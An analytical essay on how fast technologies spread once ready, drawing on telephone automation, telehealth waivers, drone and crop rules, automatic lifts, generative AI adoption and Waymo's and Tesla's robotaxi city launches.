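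Mechanical switching took about ninety years to fully replace manual telephone exchanges in AT&T's network. The mechanical switch was invented in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and closed its last manual exchange in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) studied why this took so long in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. They used more than 26,000 newspaper pages and AT&T's records to date the changeover to dial service in 688 cities up to April 1940.

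Most of these cities were small enough to switch everyone in a single day, and employment of operators then fell by nearly half. Large cities had several exchanges and converted them piecemeal. Nationally, dial service covered 32% of AT&T's system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, rising about 3 points a year in both decades. The remaining 40% took another 38 years. Until 1940, at least, the national pattern was close to that of the imaginary country in which one city opens each quarter.

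Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the first thirty years of delay partly to the state of the technology, which saved little money in AT&T's early trials, and partly to organisation. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote the billing tickets, helped lost callers and dealt with emergencies. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, which they could not dial until AT&T put letters next to the digits. The company also had to supply new handsets and directories, rewire its exchanges, hire mechanics, teach the public to dial and get regulators to approve new prices.

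Their model shows how such connections can keep a firm from adopting a machine that would otherwise be profitable. Suppose automating a task lowers the cost of each activity that depends on it by α/2, and using the same method for connected tasks saves β. If β is greater than α/2, automating the central task alone loses money however cheap the machine is. The firm has to change everything together or wait for a better machine.

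Size mainly explains the next sixty years. Organisation explains less, because AT&T had by then developed a standard procedure for converting an exchange. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers can make about a billion, and the work of connecting them by hand grows much faster than the number of customers. Machines therefore saved far more in large cities. By 1940, 98% of the fifty largest cities in the sample had converted at least partly, compared with 79% of the next fifty, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the rest. This pattern matches the threshold model almost exactly, except that the towns were growing while the machines improved.

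Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that AT&T was slow to automate because it was a regulated monopoly. They argue that regulators let the company raise its prices to cover new equipment, so it had good reason to invest. They add that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But state postal organisations ran the telephones in both countries, so we can't tell from the comparison whether competition would have made the change faster.

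Although telephone service was automated slowly across the country, operators were not protected when their own city switched. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross found that these operators were more likely, ten years later, to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work. Later groups of young women were no less likely to have work, because clerical and service jobs grew.

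### Old factories and new motors

The economist Paul David had made a similar argument about electric motors in 1990. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners first used electricity by replacing the engine with a large motor. This saved some fuel but left the building and the work unchanged.

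The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings. That required a new factory, or something close to one, and it made little sense to scrap an old one that still earned money, so part of the delay was the time old factories took to reach the end of their useful lives. David was writing when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, and he suggested that computers might need a similarly long period of redesign.

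Replacement cycles make adoption more gradual for the same reason that varied thresholds do. Factories wear out in different years, so their owners face the decision in different years, even if they all agree that the new system is better.

### Does software escape these delays?

These earlier technologies may be a poor guide to how AI spreads, because someone had to breed the corn, build the ships and install the switches, whereas a chatbot runs on a phone or laptop that its user already owns. Comin and Mestieri's trends, extended to a technology invented in 2022, predict a lag of about eight years in the West and nine elsewhere. Even that looks far too long for chatbots, given ChatGPT's uptake in its first two months.

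The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming used surveys of Americans to compare the spread of generative AI with that of the internet and the personal computer. According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), nearly 40% of adults aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer had reached 20% after three, the earliest point the researchers could measure.

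The comparison depends on the start date chosen for each technology. Bick and his colleagues count from the first mass-market product, which they take to be the IBM PC in 1981 for computers and the opening to commercial traffic in 1995 for the internet. Comin and Mestieri date the same two technologies to 1973 and 1983. By those dates, each took more than ten years to reach 20% adoption, but dating generative AI the same way would also put its start before ChatGPT.

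More importantly, the three technologies differed in how much new equipment people had to buy. Someone who wanted a computer in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine, and someone who wanted the internet in 1997 needed a computer and a connection. Generative AI arrived after people had spent forty years buying both. Its speed is good evidence for the objection, since it shows how fast a technology can spread when the equipment is already there, but it is poor evidence about uses of AI that need new equipment, such as robots and driverless cars.

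Later figures show continued growth. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reports that about 41% of people in Bick and Blandin's Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI for work in November 2025, compared with 28% of workers in August 2024. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts use for any purpose at 62% in May 2026. If that is comparable with the figure of 40% for August 2024, use has since grown by about 1 percentage point a month, roughly half its earlier average pace. But while the lab lists two surveys in which use at work is still rising towards 50%, it also lists one in which it has fallen.

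All of these figures count any use, so a person who once asked a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as a programmer who works with one all day. Only a quarter of users in the Stanford summary report using the tools every day, or about 15% of everyone surveyed. The figures for computers and the internet also count any use, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but it only covers how quickly people first used each technology. Comin and Mestieri's results suggest that first use is a poor measure of economic effect. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), the survey team's newest paper, accordingly measures both whether workers use generative AI and how they use it in their jobs.

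The share of people using AI also doesn't show how widely their employers have adopted it. Allen reports that only about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data. Part of the gap between 41% and 18% exists because the firm figure counts a shop with three employees as much as a company with 30,000. A worker can also start using a chatbot in an afternoon without anyone changing how the firm runs, much as a factory could replace its steam engine with an electric motor without reorganizing the work.

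Replacing equipment therefore seems to be the historical cause of delay that matters least for AI that runs on ordinary computers. Local adaptation matters less than it did for corn, but it still matters because hospitals keep different records and states have different tax rules. The need to reorganise work applies most fully to AI, because it doesn't depend on the technology being physical. Reorganising took AT&T decades, even though it had the equipment, money and engineers.

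Some uses of AI don't require a firm to reorganise. Feigenbaum and Gross borrow a distinction from the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb between tools that fit into an existing task and tools that bring benefits only after a firm redesigns the system around them. A bank can add software that flags suspicious payments without changing anything else, and this use of AI spread relatively quickly. AI for drug discovery spread more slowly, because finding more candidate drugs is of limited use until a company can also test more of them.

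## What happened when a barrier was removed all at once?

A legal barrier, unlike old equipment or routines, can disappear everywhere on the same day. The lifted-ban model predicts that use will then jump if an overhang has built up and setup is quick. Five past cases provide a rough test of this.

### Medicare and the video appointment

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, used to pay for very few remote appointments. Under the old rules, described in KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026), patients generally had to live in a rural area, and they had to travel to a clinic to talk to the doctor remotely. The doctor had to have treated them in the past three years, and a phone call without video did not count. In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the health secretary waived many of these rules.

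The technology had been ready for years. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, started a home telehealth programme in 2003, according to *Telehealth Access and Substitution in the VHA*. By 2020 most doctors and many patients owned a phone or laptop with a camera.

Medicare telehealth visits rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020, according to CMS (2021), the agency that runs the programme. Use had already been growing quickly from a very low level. MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, found in *Telehealth services and the Medicare program* (2016) that visits grew by over 500% between 2008 and 2014. MedPAC (2018) found a further 79% rise in visits per beneficiary by 2016, when there were just over 300,000 visits. Both figures equal growth of roughly a third each year. At that rate, the 63-fold increase that happened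 in a single year would have taken about 14 years. It would have taken nearly 290 years if visits had risen by the same number each year, at the average for 2016 to 2019.

Use then fell back, though nowhere near to where it started. CMS's *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026) gives the share of patients who had at least one telehealth service, among those who received any care that telehealth could have provided. The share was 48% in 2020, 34% in 2021, 29% in 2022, 25% in 2023 and 2024, and 23% in 2025. That last figure is 6.4 million people, compared with 108,000 in 2016. (The newer count includes phone calls, so the two are not quite alike.)

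KFF describes current telehealth use as nearly twice the level before the pandemic, which makes the lasting change look much smaller than a comparison with 2016 would. Its baseline is the first quarter of 2020, when 6.9% of patients used telehealth, but that quarter includes the first weeks of the pandemic and of the waiver. In all of 2016, only 0.3% of beneficiaries used it.

The threshold model would produce this pattern if the benefit rose temporarily and adopters could change their minds. During the pandemic, video appointments let patients avoid waiting rooms where they might be infected. Once that danger had passed, patients and doctors with high thresholds went back to meeting in person, while those with lower thresholds kept using video.

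### Was it the waiver or the pandemic?

The waiver and the pandemic arrived in the same month, so Medicare's own figures can't separate their effects. The Veterans Health Administration is a useful comparison because its doctors never depended on Medicare's payment rules. *Sociodemographic patterns of provider-to-home telehealth use within the Veterans Health Administration* (Dardashti, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025) reports video visits to patients at home. These rose from 1.3 per 1,000 patients in the last quarter of 2015 to 34 in the first quarter of 2020, then averaged 348 a quarter from April 2020 to March 2023.

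Veterans' use of video visits rose about tenfold, and no change in Medicare's rules explains the rise. But their use had already been doubling every year, so the increase equaled only about three years of growth at the earlier rate, compared with 14 for Medicare. One would expect this if the VHA had been steadily adopting useful video visits while Medicare's rules let an overhang build up. The comparison is rough because the VHA figures leave out phone calls and average over three years, and because the VHA relaxed its own rules on video software in 2020.

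Differences between urban and rural patients are weak evidence of the waiver's effect. Medicare's old rules mainly excluded city dwellers, and by 2024 they were using telehealth more than rural patients (26% versus 19%, according to KFF). The waiver could explain that gap, but urban veterans also overtook rural ones in early 2020, and the VHA had no such rule to waive. Better internet connections in cities could explain both patterns.

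The best evidence on the rule itself comes from October 2025, when Congress let the waiver lapse during a government shutdown and there was no pandemic to distort the comparison. *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown* (Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) compared the first 17 days of October with the previous three months, using records from a large network of hospitals and clinics. The share of visits held remotely fell by 24% for patients in traditional Medicare and by 13% for patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the programme, which can cover telehealth without the waiver.

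The gap of 11 percentage points is a cautious estimate of the rule's effect in those two weeks. A permanent ban would presumably do much more. Many doctors expected Congress to pay them retroactively, which it did in November, and Medicare covered mental health care at home regardless of the waiver. Congress has since extended the waiver to the end of 2027.

Payment seems to matter for private insurance too, though the evidence is less clear. Some states required insurers to pay as much for a remote visit as for one in person, and *Telehealth payment parity and outpatient service utilization* compares changes in use across states that passed such laws at different times between 2019 and 2021. The laws were associated with more telehealth visits among workers in large employers' self-funded plans, but not significantly more in small employers' insured plans. This is the opposite of what we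 would expect, since state insurance law generally doesn't bind self-funded plans. Perhaps the companies that administer both kinds of plan changed their rates for everyone, or the states that passed these laws differed in some other way.

Without a pandemic, the waiver would probably have produced a much slower rise in telehealth use. Several private insurers already covered telehealth in 2016, yet MedPAC found that it was not widely used outside Medicare either. The pandemic therefore accounts for most of the height of the peak, but Medicare could not have reached it without the waiver, because most of its patients could not otherwise have had a covered appointment at home. It is harder to say how much of the remaining use is due to each cause, because the pandemic also made millions of people learn how to hold a video appointment.

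The government also removed several barriers at once. It lifted the limits on place and type of provider, and it relaxed enforcement of medical privacy law for video calls so that doctors could use ordinary software. If it had kept any one of these rules, the jump might have been much smaller.

### Drones could fly, but not far

In the United States, the law remained a barrier to commercial drone use after suitable drones went on sale. By about 2013 a hobbyist could buy a small drone with a good camera and fly it without a licence, but a photographer who wanted to charge for the same flight needed an individual exemption from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and usually a licence to fly a crewed aircraft. In August 2016 a general rule, known as Part 107, replaced these requirements with a written test.

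The FAA's yearly counts show about 20,000 licensed drone pilots at the end of 2016, 69,000 a year later, 106,000 at the end of 2018 and 160,000 at the end of 2019. In the first four months, the FAA licensed several times as many pilots as the number of exemptions it had granted in the previous two years (a little over 5,000, though one exemption could cover a whole company). After that, the total rose at a nearly constant rate of around 50,000 a year. This steady growth suggests that most of these pilots found a use for drones later, as builders, surveyors and farmers worked out what to do with them. If most had already been waiting to fly, the total would have jumped early and then levelled off.

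Drone delivery barely grew after the 2016 rule. Amazon had announced its plans for delivery drones in 2013, but the rule required the pilot to keep the aircraft in sight, which ruled out most useful delivery trips. A delivery company also had to get certified as an airline. Wing, Alphabet's drone company, became the first to do so in 2019, and the FAA didn't propose a general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight until August 2025. Judging the 2016 rule only by its effect on parcels would therefore suggest that legal change does nothing, even though the rule increased the number of roof inspections.

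### The same seeds on two continents

In 1996, American farmers first planted soybeans engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. These soybeans covered 17% of the national soybean area in 1997 and 68% in 2001, according to US Department of Agriculture surveys. That is about 13 percentage points a year, faster than hybrid corn spread nationally. Farmers could sow the new seed with their existing machines, and it made weeding simpler.

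This adoption was fast, but it is weak evidence about the effect of removing barriers. Regulators cleared the soybeans at about the time seed companies were ready to sell them, so no overhang had built up. Permission also didn't determine how fast adoption went. Corn engineered to kill insects reached farmers at the same time and under the same laws, yet its share of the corn area rose only from about 8% in 1997 to 19% in 2000. It was worth paying for mainly where the pest it killed was a serious problem.

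The European Union approved one insect-resistant maize for planting in 1998 and then stopped approving new genetically modified crops. It lifted this unofficial moratorium in 2004, when American farmers had been growing such crops for eight years. Hardly anything changed in European fields. The only crop approved for planting after that was a starch potato, in 2010, and its maker gave up on selling it in Europe two years later. The 1998 maize covers roughly 0.1% of the EU's arable land, nearly all of it in Spain.

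The moratorium was only one of several barriers. Member states still had to vote on each crop, some banned the approved maize within their borders, and many supermarkets would not stock the food. In 2015 the EU made national bans easier, and more than half its members promptly used the new power. Yet European farmers feed their animals enormous quantities of imported genetically modified soya, so opposition to growing a crop evidently doesn't have to extend to using it.

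### Ride-hailing did not wait

In the cases so far, people mostly obeyed the rule until it changed, but Uber did not. It began offering rides in San Francisco in 2010, and regulators ordered it to stop within months. It changed its name from UberCab and kept operating. By the time California created a legal category for such companies in 2013, ordinary drivers were already carrying passengers in their own cars across the state's big cities. Rides would not have jumped when the law changed, because the pent-up demand had already been met.

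Some places did keep ride-hailing out, and those make a better test. In New York State outside New York City, insurance law effectively prevented private drivers from carrying passengers through an app. The legislature changed the law in 2017, and Uber and Lyft started service in cities such as Buffalo and Rochester on 29 June, the day the change took effect. In Austin, Texas, both companies left in May 2016 after voters upheld fingerprint checks for drivers. They returned a year later, on the day the governor signed a state law that overrode the city's rule.

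These jumps in deployment were about as sudden as they could be. It is less certain that total use jumped as sharply. Smaller apps had filled much of the gap in Austin, so some of Uber's new rides there must have come from them. But these services opened much faster than Waymo, which spends months preparing a city. Drivers already owned cars, and passengers already owned phones, many with the app installed from trips elsewhere.

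### Did a strike bring in the automatic lift?

According to a popular story, automatic lifts worked for fifty years before people would ride in them. Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, told it on American radio as a lesson for makers of self-driving cars. The industry had a driverless lift in 1900, but passengers stepped in, saw no operator and stepped out. In 1945, a strike by New York's lift operators kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs. Building owners demanded a change, and reassuring advertisements and recorded voices persuaded the public to ride.

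The strike was real and disruptive. The Timaru Herald's *LIFT WORKERS’ STRIKE* (1945) reports that it was in its fifth day on 28 September, with thousands idle and both sides agreeing to arbitration. The weak part of the account is the claim that the technology had been ready for fifty years. If that were right, this would be a good example of a long overhang behind a social barrier.

Lee Gray, the lift historian who was Henn's expert, gives a more technical account in his own articles. He explains in *The History of Operatorless Elevators* that the first push-button lifts answered one call at a time. Passengers had to open and close the doors themselves, and the car stopped level with the floor only if it travelled slowly. These lifts were tolerable in buildings with little traffic but unworkable in busy office blocks. In the mid-1920s the manufacturer Otis introduced a system that collected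 several passengers on one trip, and sold it to owners of apartment buildings as a way to save wages. Two lifts running day and night needed four operators, at about $4,000 a year. Some owners were therefore replacing operators two decades before the strike.

Offices had to wait for better controls. The first new office building with self-service lifts opened in Dallas in 1950, a few months before one in New Orleans, according to the Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011). Time's *Goods & Services* reports Otis's claim that an electronic system in an Illinois insurance building made such lifts practical in busy offices "for the first time", at a price only 2.5% higher than that of ordinary ones. But in a patent filed in 1950, an Otis construction supervisor called lifts without operators impractical for offices with heavy traffic, according to Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator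 Cab Design*. He proposed moving the operators to a control desk, where they would watch each car on television.

Passengers' fear was also real. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a 1954 *New Yorker* article saying that the public was still wary and that operators would run many new automatic lifts until tenants were brave enough to press the buttons. But this is evidence of a delay of a few years after the machines were good enough for offices, far short of the fifty years in the story.

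Employment figures show no sudden change after the 1945 strike. The Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex* and its companion tables list about 87,000 lift operators in the United States in 1940, 97,000 in 1950, 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970. The number rose over the decade of the strike and fell most steeply in the 1960s.

New York's figures fit the story better. A union leader estimated that the number of operators in the city fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, according to a news report reproduced by Realtime 1960s (1963). If that is about right, New York shed operators much faster than the rest of the country, and memories of the strike may have been one reason. High wages and many tall offices would have had the same effect. Parziale (2021), in a thesis on the strike, emphasises that employers responded politically to the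 strikes of that period, through the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted sympathy strikes and other union tactics.

The evidence that the strike caused the change is therefore weak. A proper test would compare orders for automatic lifts in New York with orders in similar cities that had no strike. The simpler explanation is that automatic lifts spread gradually through offices from about 1950 because they started to work well then and owners replaced their old lifts at different times.

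### Jumps, ramps and non-events

Some cases belong in two places because the same change in the law had different effects across uses or countries.

| Outcome | Case | How long the technology had been ready | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | Medicare telehealth, 2020 | About 17 years | 63 times as many visits in a year, then 57% fewer users by 2025 |
| Jump | Ride-hailing in upstate New York, 2017 | About 5 years | Service began the same day |
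| Slow ramp | Paid drone flights in sight of the pilot, 2016 | About 3 years | Around 50,000 more licensed pilots a year |
| Slow ramp | Engineered soybeans in the US, 1996 | Hardly at all | From 17% to 68% of the area in four years |
| Slow ramp | Automatic lifts in offices, about 1950 | Hardly at all | Most operators' jobs went over two decades |
| No change | Drone delivery, 2016 | Still in trials | Other rules kept it to small projects |
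| No change | Engineered crops in the EU, 2004 | About 8 years | One more crop approved, then withdrawn |

("Slow" is relative here. Four years is quick for farming, but it is not a jump.)

In both jumps, the people involved already owned the equipment they needed. A doctor with a laptop or a driver with a car could start within a day, and thousands could start at once without waiting for a supplier. The rule that was lifted was also the last one in the way, or the authorities lifted the others with it. Having the technology ready long before was not enough, as Europe's crops show. An eager industry was not enough either, since Amazon had wanted delivery drones for years.

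Ride-hailing companies knew from other cities that people wanted their service, but it took an emergency to get most patients to use telehealth. The jump in telehealth use is therefore a doubtful guide to what an ordinary change in the law would do.

Seven rows are far too few to show how often removing a barrier produces a jump, and they are not a fair sample. People remember the month when doctors moved online, and journalists retell the strike because it makes a good story, but hardly anyone writes about a repealed rule that turned out not to matter. The end of the EU's moratorium was recorded mainly because the quarrel around it was so loud, and there must be many cases that drew less attention.

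A fairer test would include every case where a rule was removed, whatever happened next. For instance, a researcher could list every restriction that Medicare waived in March 2020 and measure the use of each service before and after. Until someone does this for a range of industries, forecasters should assume that jumps are less common than they are among the famous cases.

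## What does it take to open a new city to driverless cars?

Uber and Lyft could start in Buffalo on the day the law changed because their drivers already owned cars. A robotaxi company has to supply its own cars and prepare both the cars and the city first. In Denver, the law did not delay this work, because Colorado has allowed driverless cars since 2017, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Waymo began collecting three-dimensional data on Denver's streets in September 2025 and took its first public riders there a year later.

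### From the first map to the first fare

Waymo follows much the same steps in each new city. People first drive the cars around to map the streets. Then the software drives while a trained specialist sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. After that, the cars run without anyone at the wheel. Axios' *Waymo debuts in Minneapolis* (2025) describes these steps in Minneapolis, where Waymo planned to test downtown first and then spread outwards. The company's German launch also begins with mapping and specialist drivers, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

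While the specialists are aboard, Waymo compares the cars' driving with a proven baseline and looks for anything peculiar to the city. It adjusts the software where necessary and tests the result in simulation and on the road. Waymo wrote in *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) that these local differences "are becoming fewer with every city". That would be a good reason to expect faster launches, but Waymo gave no count of the differences.

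Next, the specialists get out and Waymo's own staff become the only passengers. Waymo announced on 8 July 2026 that it would soon reach this stage in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. By mid-August a couple of dozen cars were driving around Denver, often empty. After the staff-only stage, Waymo invites members of the public from a waiting list, and finally lets anyone with the app book a ride. The invited group can be large; Dallas had nearly 150,000 riders before Waymo opened the service to everyone.

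Waymo spent most of the time it took to open San Diego with a specialist at the wheel. It started driving there on 3 November 2025, according to *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit* (Wessling, 2025). The stages with a specialist at the wheel took about eight months, staff-only rides took a little under two, and the invitation period took six weeks.

The process continues after service opens to everyone. When Waymo opened on Dallas's streets, it was only about to begin driverless tests on the city's freeways, and in Denver it will need a separate permit to serve the airport. Service areas also grow. The first is usually about 50 square miles, and Phoenix, the oldest, now has 350. In late October 2026 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in one week across five places it already served. A count of cities leaves out this growth, though it covers as much ground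 as five new cities of Denver's starting size.

### What the map is for

An HD map is a detailed three-dimensional map that a company makes of an area before its cars drive themselves there. It shows the kerbs, lane edges, crossings, stop lines, signs and traffic lights, and includes rules such as which lanes allow left turns. Ordinary navigation maps leave out most of this because a human driver can see it.

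The map also helps the car work out where it is. Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres among tall buildings, which is more than the width of a lane. The car therefore uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, to record thousands of points on nearby walls, kerbs and poles. Software places these points on the map using its best guess of the car's position, then looks for the small correction that makes them fit. In the textbook version, it chooses the rotation R and the shift t that minimise

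Σ ‖R pᵢ + t − mᵢ‖²

- pᵢ is a measured point, placed according to the guessed position.
- mᵢ is the nearest matching point on the map.
- The sum adds up the squared distances between all such pairs.

If every measured kerb and wall appears 30 centimetres to the left of its mapped position, the car is 30 centimetres to the right of its estimated position. Such methods can locate a car to within about ten centimetres. The software can then look for traffic lights where the map shows them and devote more computation to things that move.

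Roads change, so the map needs constant upkeep. Cars can compare their sensor readings with the map on every trip and report any mismatch, and the company can correct the map for the whole fleet. A fleet of hundreds checks the main streets many times a day, but a fleet of 25 would check them much less often, which makes an up-to-date map relatively more expensive in a small town. A map made in advance won't show that a road crew closed a lane an hour ago, so the cars also have to recognise cones and barriers. Waymo's cars got into trouble in construction zones in California.

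### Depots, chargers and fire crews

Robotaxis need depots where workers can clean, service and charge them between rides. Waymo was still preparing its depots two weeks before the Denver opening. It also keeps crews in every area who can reach a stuck car, switch it to manual control and drive it away, but they can't always do so quickly. After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, some Waymo cars stopped, blocked traffic for hours and needed tow trucks once their batteries had died.

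Emergency services have to learn how to deal with a driverless car that gets in the way of a fire engine or ambulance. Denver's fire department planned training with Waymo on this.

Remote assistance is easier to share between cities. Waymo's support staff respond to calls from passengers in the car and to alerts about anything unusual, such as a door that stays open too long, rather than watching each of the 3,500 cars all the time. They can also advise the software about a confusing scene, but the software keeps control of the steering. One support centre can serve many cities, so its cost depends on the number of cars, not the number of cities.

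Supplying cars to a new city has become less of an obstacle. Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* reported that a new car could carry public passengers within hours of reaching its local depot. The fleet had just over 1,500 cars in May 2025 and more than doubled in the following 15 months.

### Fifteen cities

Waymo served five cities at the end of 2025: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Wessling (2025), in *Waymo launching driverless robotaxis in 5 more cities*, described staff-only rides starting in the next group that November. Public openings followed quickly:

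| Date in 2026 | New places | Total |
|---|---|---|
| By mid-February | Miami | 6 |
| 24 February | Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando | 10 |
| 7 April | Nashville | 11 |
| 1 September | Denver, San Diego, Tampa | 14 |
| 14 September | Las Vegas | 15 |

The totals up to September agree with Waymo's count of 14. *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026) gives 16 metropolitan areas after the last opening, probably because it divides them differently.

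After opening its Phoenix service to everyone, Waymo took nearly five years to reach five cities, then added ten more in less than nine months of 2026. At the earlier pace, adding those ten would have taken more than ten years. Mileage grew less abruptly, roughly doubling from a little over 2 million driverless miles a week in November 2025 to an average of 3.9 million a week in the second quarter of 2026.

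### Are launches getting faster?

Ideally, we would measure every city from the first day of mapping, but some start dates are less reliable than others. For Dallas, for example, the start date is the day of Waymo's announcement, and mapping may have begun earlier or later.

| City | Start of local work | First driverless public rides | Time taken | Further time until open to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
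| Phoenix | 2016 | Summer 2019 | About 3 years | About 15 months |
| Dallas | July 2025 | February 2026 | 7 months | 5 months |
| Denver | September 2025 | September 2026 | 12 months | Not open by late October |
| San Diego | November 2025 | September 2026 | 10 months | 6 weeks |
| Las Vegas | November 2025 | September 2026 | 10 months | Not open by late October |
| Detroit | November 2025 | None by late October | Over 11 months | – |
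| Minneapolis | November 2025 | None by late October | Over 11 months | – |

Launches are faster than they were in Phoenix, where Waymo was still developing the technology. The *Autonomous Driving FAQ* dates the first public riders there to 2017, but they rode with a specialist in the car for another two years. San Francisco was also slow. Selected members of the public could ride from 2021, Waymo (2022) announced the first rides without a specialist the following March, and the service opened to everyone only in June 2024.

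The recent cities, however, show no sign that the time is still falling. Dallas started first and was the quickest. San Diego's time may reflect the wait for permission as much as the setup work, since final approval came less than two weeks before the first riders. Waymo had also sent test cars to San Diego and Las Vegas earlier in 2025, and counting from those visits would add several months to both times.

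A table of finished launches would leave out Detroit and Minneapolis, making the average launch time look too short. Waymo started driving in Detroit on the same day as in San Diego. Snow may partly explain why Detroit is taking longer, since none of the places Waymo served in 2025 had regular heavy snowfall. In *Steps to autonomous cars* (2018), the technology analyst Benedict Evans argued that people should ask where cars will drive themselves as well as when, because Phoenix is easier than San Francisco and San Francisco easier than Naples. If companies open the easy cities first, launch times could stay flat even as the technology improves.

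The invitation period is now much shorter than it was in Phoenix. It lasted less than two months in Orlando, eleven weeks in Nashville, almost six months in Houston and nearly eight in San Antonio.

The number of cities that Waymo prepares at once has changed more than the time it spends on each. In August 2026 it was preparing about 20 more. In a steady queue, the average wait equals the number waiting divided by the number served per year. Ten openings by late October is a rate of about 12 a year, so 20 cities would imply an average preparation time of about 20 months. This is only a rough check, because the queue is growing and includes places such as New York that have not given permission. But it suggests that ten months is typical only of the quick cities. Waymo doesn't expect to carry its first riders in Toronto until 2028.

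### Cars that need less of a map

A car that could drive anywhere using only its sensors would make much of this preparation unnecessary. Tesla comes closest to testing this idea on a large scale. Its robotaxis rely on cameras, without lidar or a detailed map made in advance.

Tesla's driverless service has grown very fast. It began in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each with a supervisor aboard. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the fleet had driven 380,000 miles without a supervisor by late July 2026 and more than a million by 3 September. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that it drove 558,000 miles in its best week in October, though Waymo still drove about seven times as much.

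In Austin alone, Tesla's 438,000 miles that week exceeded Waymo's weekly average of 406,000, which led Elon Musk to declare that there had never been a real contest. Lambert points out that the Waymo figure was an average for April to June, so Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with an average one for Waymo. Even so, Tesla's mileage shows that a company can run a large driverless service in one city without the kind of map that Waymo uses.

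Tesla's experience is weaker evidence that doing without such maps makes new cities easy to open. Austin accounted for nearly four-fifths of its driverless miles in that week. If mapping were the main obstacle, a company that skips it would probably be spread more evenly. Tesla also spent many months with supervisors in its cars, much as Waymo does with its specialists, so the slow stage seems to be gaining confidence in the software rather than drawing the map. But Tesla's driving may be concentrated in Austin simply because the company chose to build up its home city first.

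By 3 November, Tesla had expanded its service to eight cities in Texas, Florida and California, according to the Chinese outlet Jiemian News (2026), but this count does not separate out cities where a person still rides along. On 2 December Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this total may also include supervised driving. According to a crowd-sourced tracker, the fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles, most of them in Texas and Florida, where the rules are light.

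A few months of driving without supervisors can't show whether Tesla's cars are somewhat safer or less safe than human drivers, because serious crashes are rare. Waymo estimated that typical drivers covering 5.4 million miles in Atlanta would have about 1.2 crashes that cause serious or fatal injuries. At that rate, human drivers would average one such crash every eight weeks if they drove as many miles each week as Tesla did in its highest-mileage week.

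Wayve, a British company whose software learns to drive from examples and also avoids detailed maps, has demonstrated less so far. It began carrying Uber passengers in London on 3 September 2026, with a licensed driver behind the wheel of every car. *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a limit of 15 cars for a one-year trial. *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the companies still needed approval to remove the driver and did not know how long that would take. The trial therefore shows that Wayve's system can drive in London under supervision, but not how soon it could drive there alone.

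Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, takes a middle course. It builds its maps from data that its cameras collect in ordinary cars, so it can map a town before any robotaxi arrives. In 2025 the Volkswagen vans using Mobileye's self-driving system in Hamburg and Oslo still had safety drivers, which put the company well behind Waymo in driverless service.

If these approaches succeed, driverless cars could spread to new cities much more suddenly. Launches are spread out over time when each city needs its own map and months of checking. A software update that let cars drive well in unfamiliar cities would make it easier to open all those cities on the same day.

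### When is a small town worth opening?

Waymo's launch announcements give dates and areas but no costs, so the opening costs and earnings in this example are invented. Suppose opening a city costs $20 million, and each car then contributes $20,000 a year after its own running costs. The time needed to earn back the opening cost is

T = C / (n × m)

where C is the opening cost, n is the number of cars and m is the yearly contribution of each car. A city with 500 cars earns $10 million a year and repays the cost in 2 years. A town with 25 cars earns $500,000 a year and needs 40 years. If the opening cost falls to $1 million, the town repays it in 2 years as well.

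The example's figure of $20,000 a year per car is possible. The price-comparison service RideWise put the average Waymo ride in 2026 at $19.69. With 500,000 rides a week and 3,500 cars, each car would take in about $145,000 a year, so the example assumes that about 14% of this is left after costs. Waymo may well earn less than $20,000 per car, or lose money on each one.

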